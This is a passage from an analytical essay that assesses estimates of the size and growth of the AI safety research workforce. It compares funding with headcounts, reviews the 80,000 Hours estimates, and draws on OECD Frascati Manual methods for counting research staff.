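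If people missing from the lists explained the whole gap, the lists would cover only 48% of the staff whom philanthropy pays for. But multi-year grants, regranting, and spending on computing, policy campaigns, conferences and trainees' stipends could explain part of it. Organisations may also receive money months before they hire anyone with it.

Together, these could account for most of the gap. Suppose that a quarter of the $566 million was for later years, a tenth of the rest was double-counted, and 15% of what remained was spent on computing and events beyond an ordinary nonprofit's costs. That would leave about $325 million, or $380,000 per listed person. These fractions are invented but not extreme, and they would raise the implied coverage from 48% to 84%. The comparison is therefore consistent with either a large undercount or a fairly small one.

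Comparing funding with headcount is even less useful for measuring growth. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount rose by 4%. Hiring usually lags funding, and his method can't show growth within existing organisations, so the difference doesn't mean that the cost per researcher doubled.

### The estimate of a few thousand

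80,000 Hours estimates that a "few thousand" people work on major AI risks. If that means 3,000, McAleese's count of 1,100 would cover only 37% of them. But the estimate presumably includes people outside McAleese's definition, such as those who work on the danger of small groups using AI to seize power. If only half of the 3,000 fitted his definition, his count would cover 73% of that half.

80,000 Hours reached its estimate by adjusting his count of 1,100 upwards, without showing how. The estimate is therefore an informed opinion about the undercount, not an independent measurement.

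Comparing the estimate of a few thousand people with earlier estimates from the same organisation is risky. The same page gives about 300 people for 2022, which would suggest tenfold growth in a few years if "a few thousand" is read as 3,000. But Hilton had already raised the 300 to 400, with another 800 people in supporting roles. On the same reading, headcount grew 2.5-fold from 1,200 if the few thousand includes supporting roles, or 7.5-fold from 400 if it includes only direct work.

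Todd estimated that thousands of people work on misalignment alone, while 80,000 Hours estimated that 1,000 work on alignment and control. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Todd meant a broader group. All of these estimates for the field are below 10,000 people.

### What a sound count would need

Governments have long measured research staff in a standard way. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the seventh edition of a guide that began in 1963, was written for research and development in general, but much of it applies directly to AI safety.

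The OECD defines an FTE as the hours someone actually spends on research divided by the hours in a normal working year. A full-time employee who gives 40% of her time to research for half a year is 0.2 of an FTE, and nobody can count as more than one FTE. The OECD warns that counting only people whose main job is research understates the total, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it. It recommends collecting both FTEs and headcounts, and generally leaving out people who spend less than a tenth of their time (about 20 working days a year) on research. Doctoral students who do research count as researchers.

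| What the OECD recommends | What most AI safety counts do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Include part-time research in proportion to the time spent | Count full-time safety teams | Too few people |
| Ask the organisations that do the research | Judge from websites and papers | Errors in both directions |
| Survey all known research organisations and a sample of the others | List groups already known for AI safety | Missing universities and companies |
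| Collect staff and spending on one form | Take them from separate sources | No way to check one against the other |
| Add up what research organisations spend | Add up what funders award | Double counting and money in the wrong year |

Sampling would be the best way to estimate how many people the lists miss. Suppose 1,000 computer science departments appear on no list. A surveyor could contact 100 of them at random and, if they had 30 FTEs working on AI safety between them, estimate 300 for the whole group. The largest organisations should all be included, as the OECD recommends, because leaving one out could change the total substantially. Six organisations account for more than a third of McAleese's technical total, so accurate answers from those six would remove much of the uncertainty about the groups he lists.

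The main obstacle is getting organisations to respond. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for almost exactly this information, and only Z.ai gave a number. Many national statistical offices can legally require responses, but nobody counting AI safety researchers has that power. Whoever runs the survey would also have to choose and publish a definition of safety research, because the standard doesn't determine whether post-training or content filtering qualifies.

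A cheaper improvement would be to ask each organisation how many safety researchers it has now and had at the end of 2022, using a single definition. That would replace the backcast for groups that still exist. Whoever runs the survey would have to find former staff of groups that have closed.

### Which findings hold up

Growth in the technical field since 2022 is well established. McAleese's count doubled, so the true number could have stayed the same or fallen only if the share of the field it covered had at least doubled too, for example from 40% to 80%. The evidence suggests that this share fell. Non-technical work almost certainly grew as well, since the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag rose more than sixfold over the same period, but the fivefold rise in staff is probably an overestimate.

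The size of the technical field is known to within a factor of about two. It probably had between 600 and 1,200 full-time equivalents in 2025, under a definition close to McAleese's. Including non-technical work and a wider range of AI risks could bring the total to a few thousand.

The growth rate is much less certain. Technical staff could plausibly have grown by anywhere from about 16% to 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, so the difference between published rates of 21% and 26% is too small to mean much. No single rate describes funding, because Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell before 2025 and then rose steeply.

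Coverage also affects estimates of theory's share:

measured share = true share × (coverage of theorists ÷ coverage of the whole field).

McAleese left out Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Wentworth and Lorell. If all five were working full-time on agent foundations in 2025, he counted 8 of its 13 researchers, or 62%, close to the estimated 60% coverage for the field as a whole. The two undercounts would then nearly cancel, and agent foundations' share of the field would be about 1.3% with or without the missing people. The number of theorists is more fragile, because one person more or fewer changes a count of 13 by about 8%.
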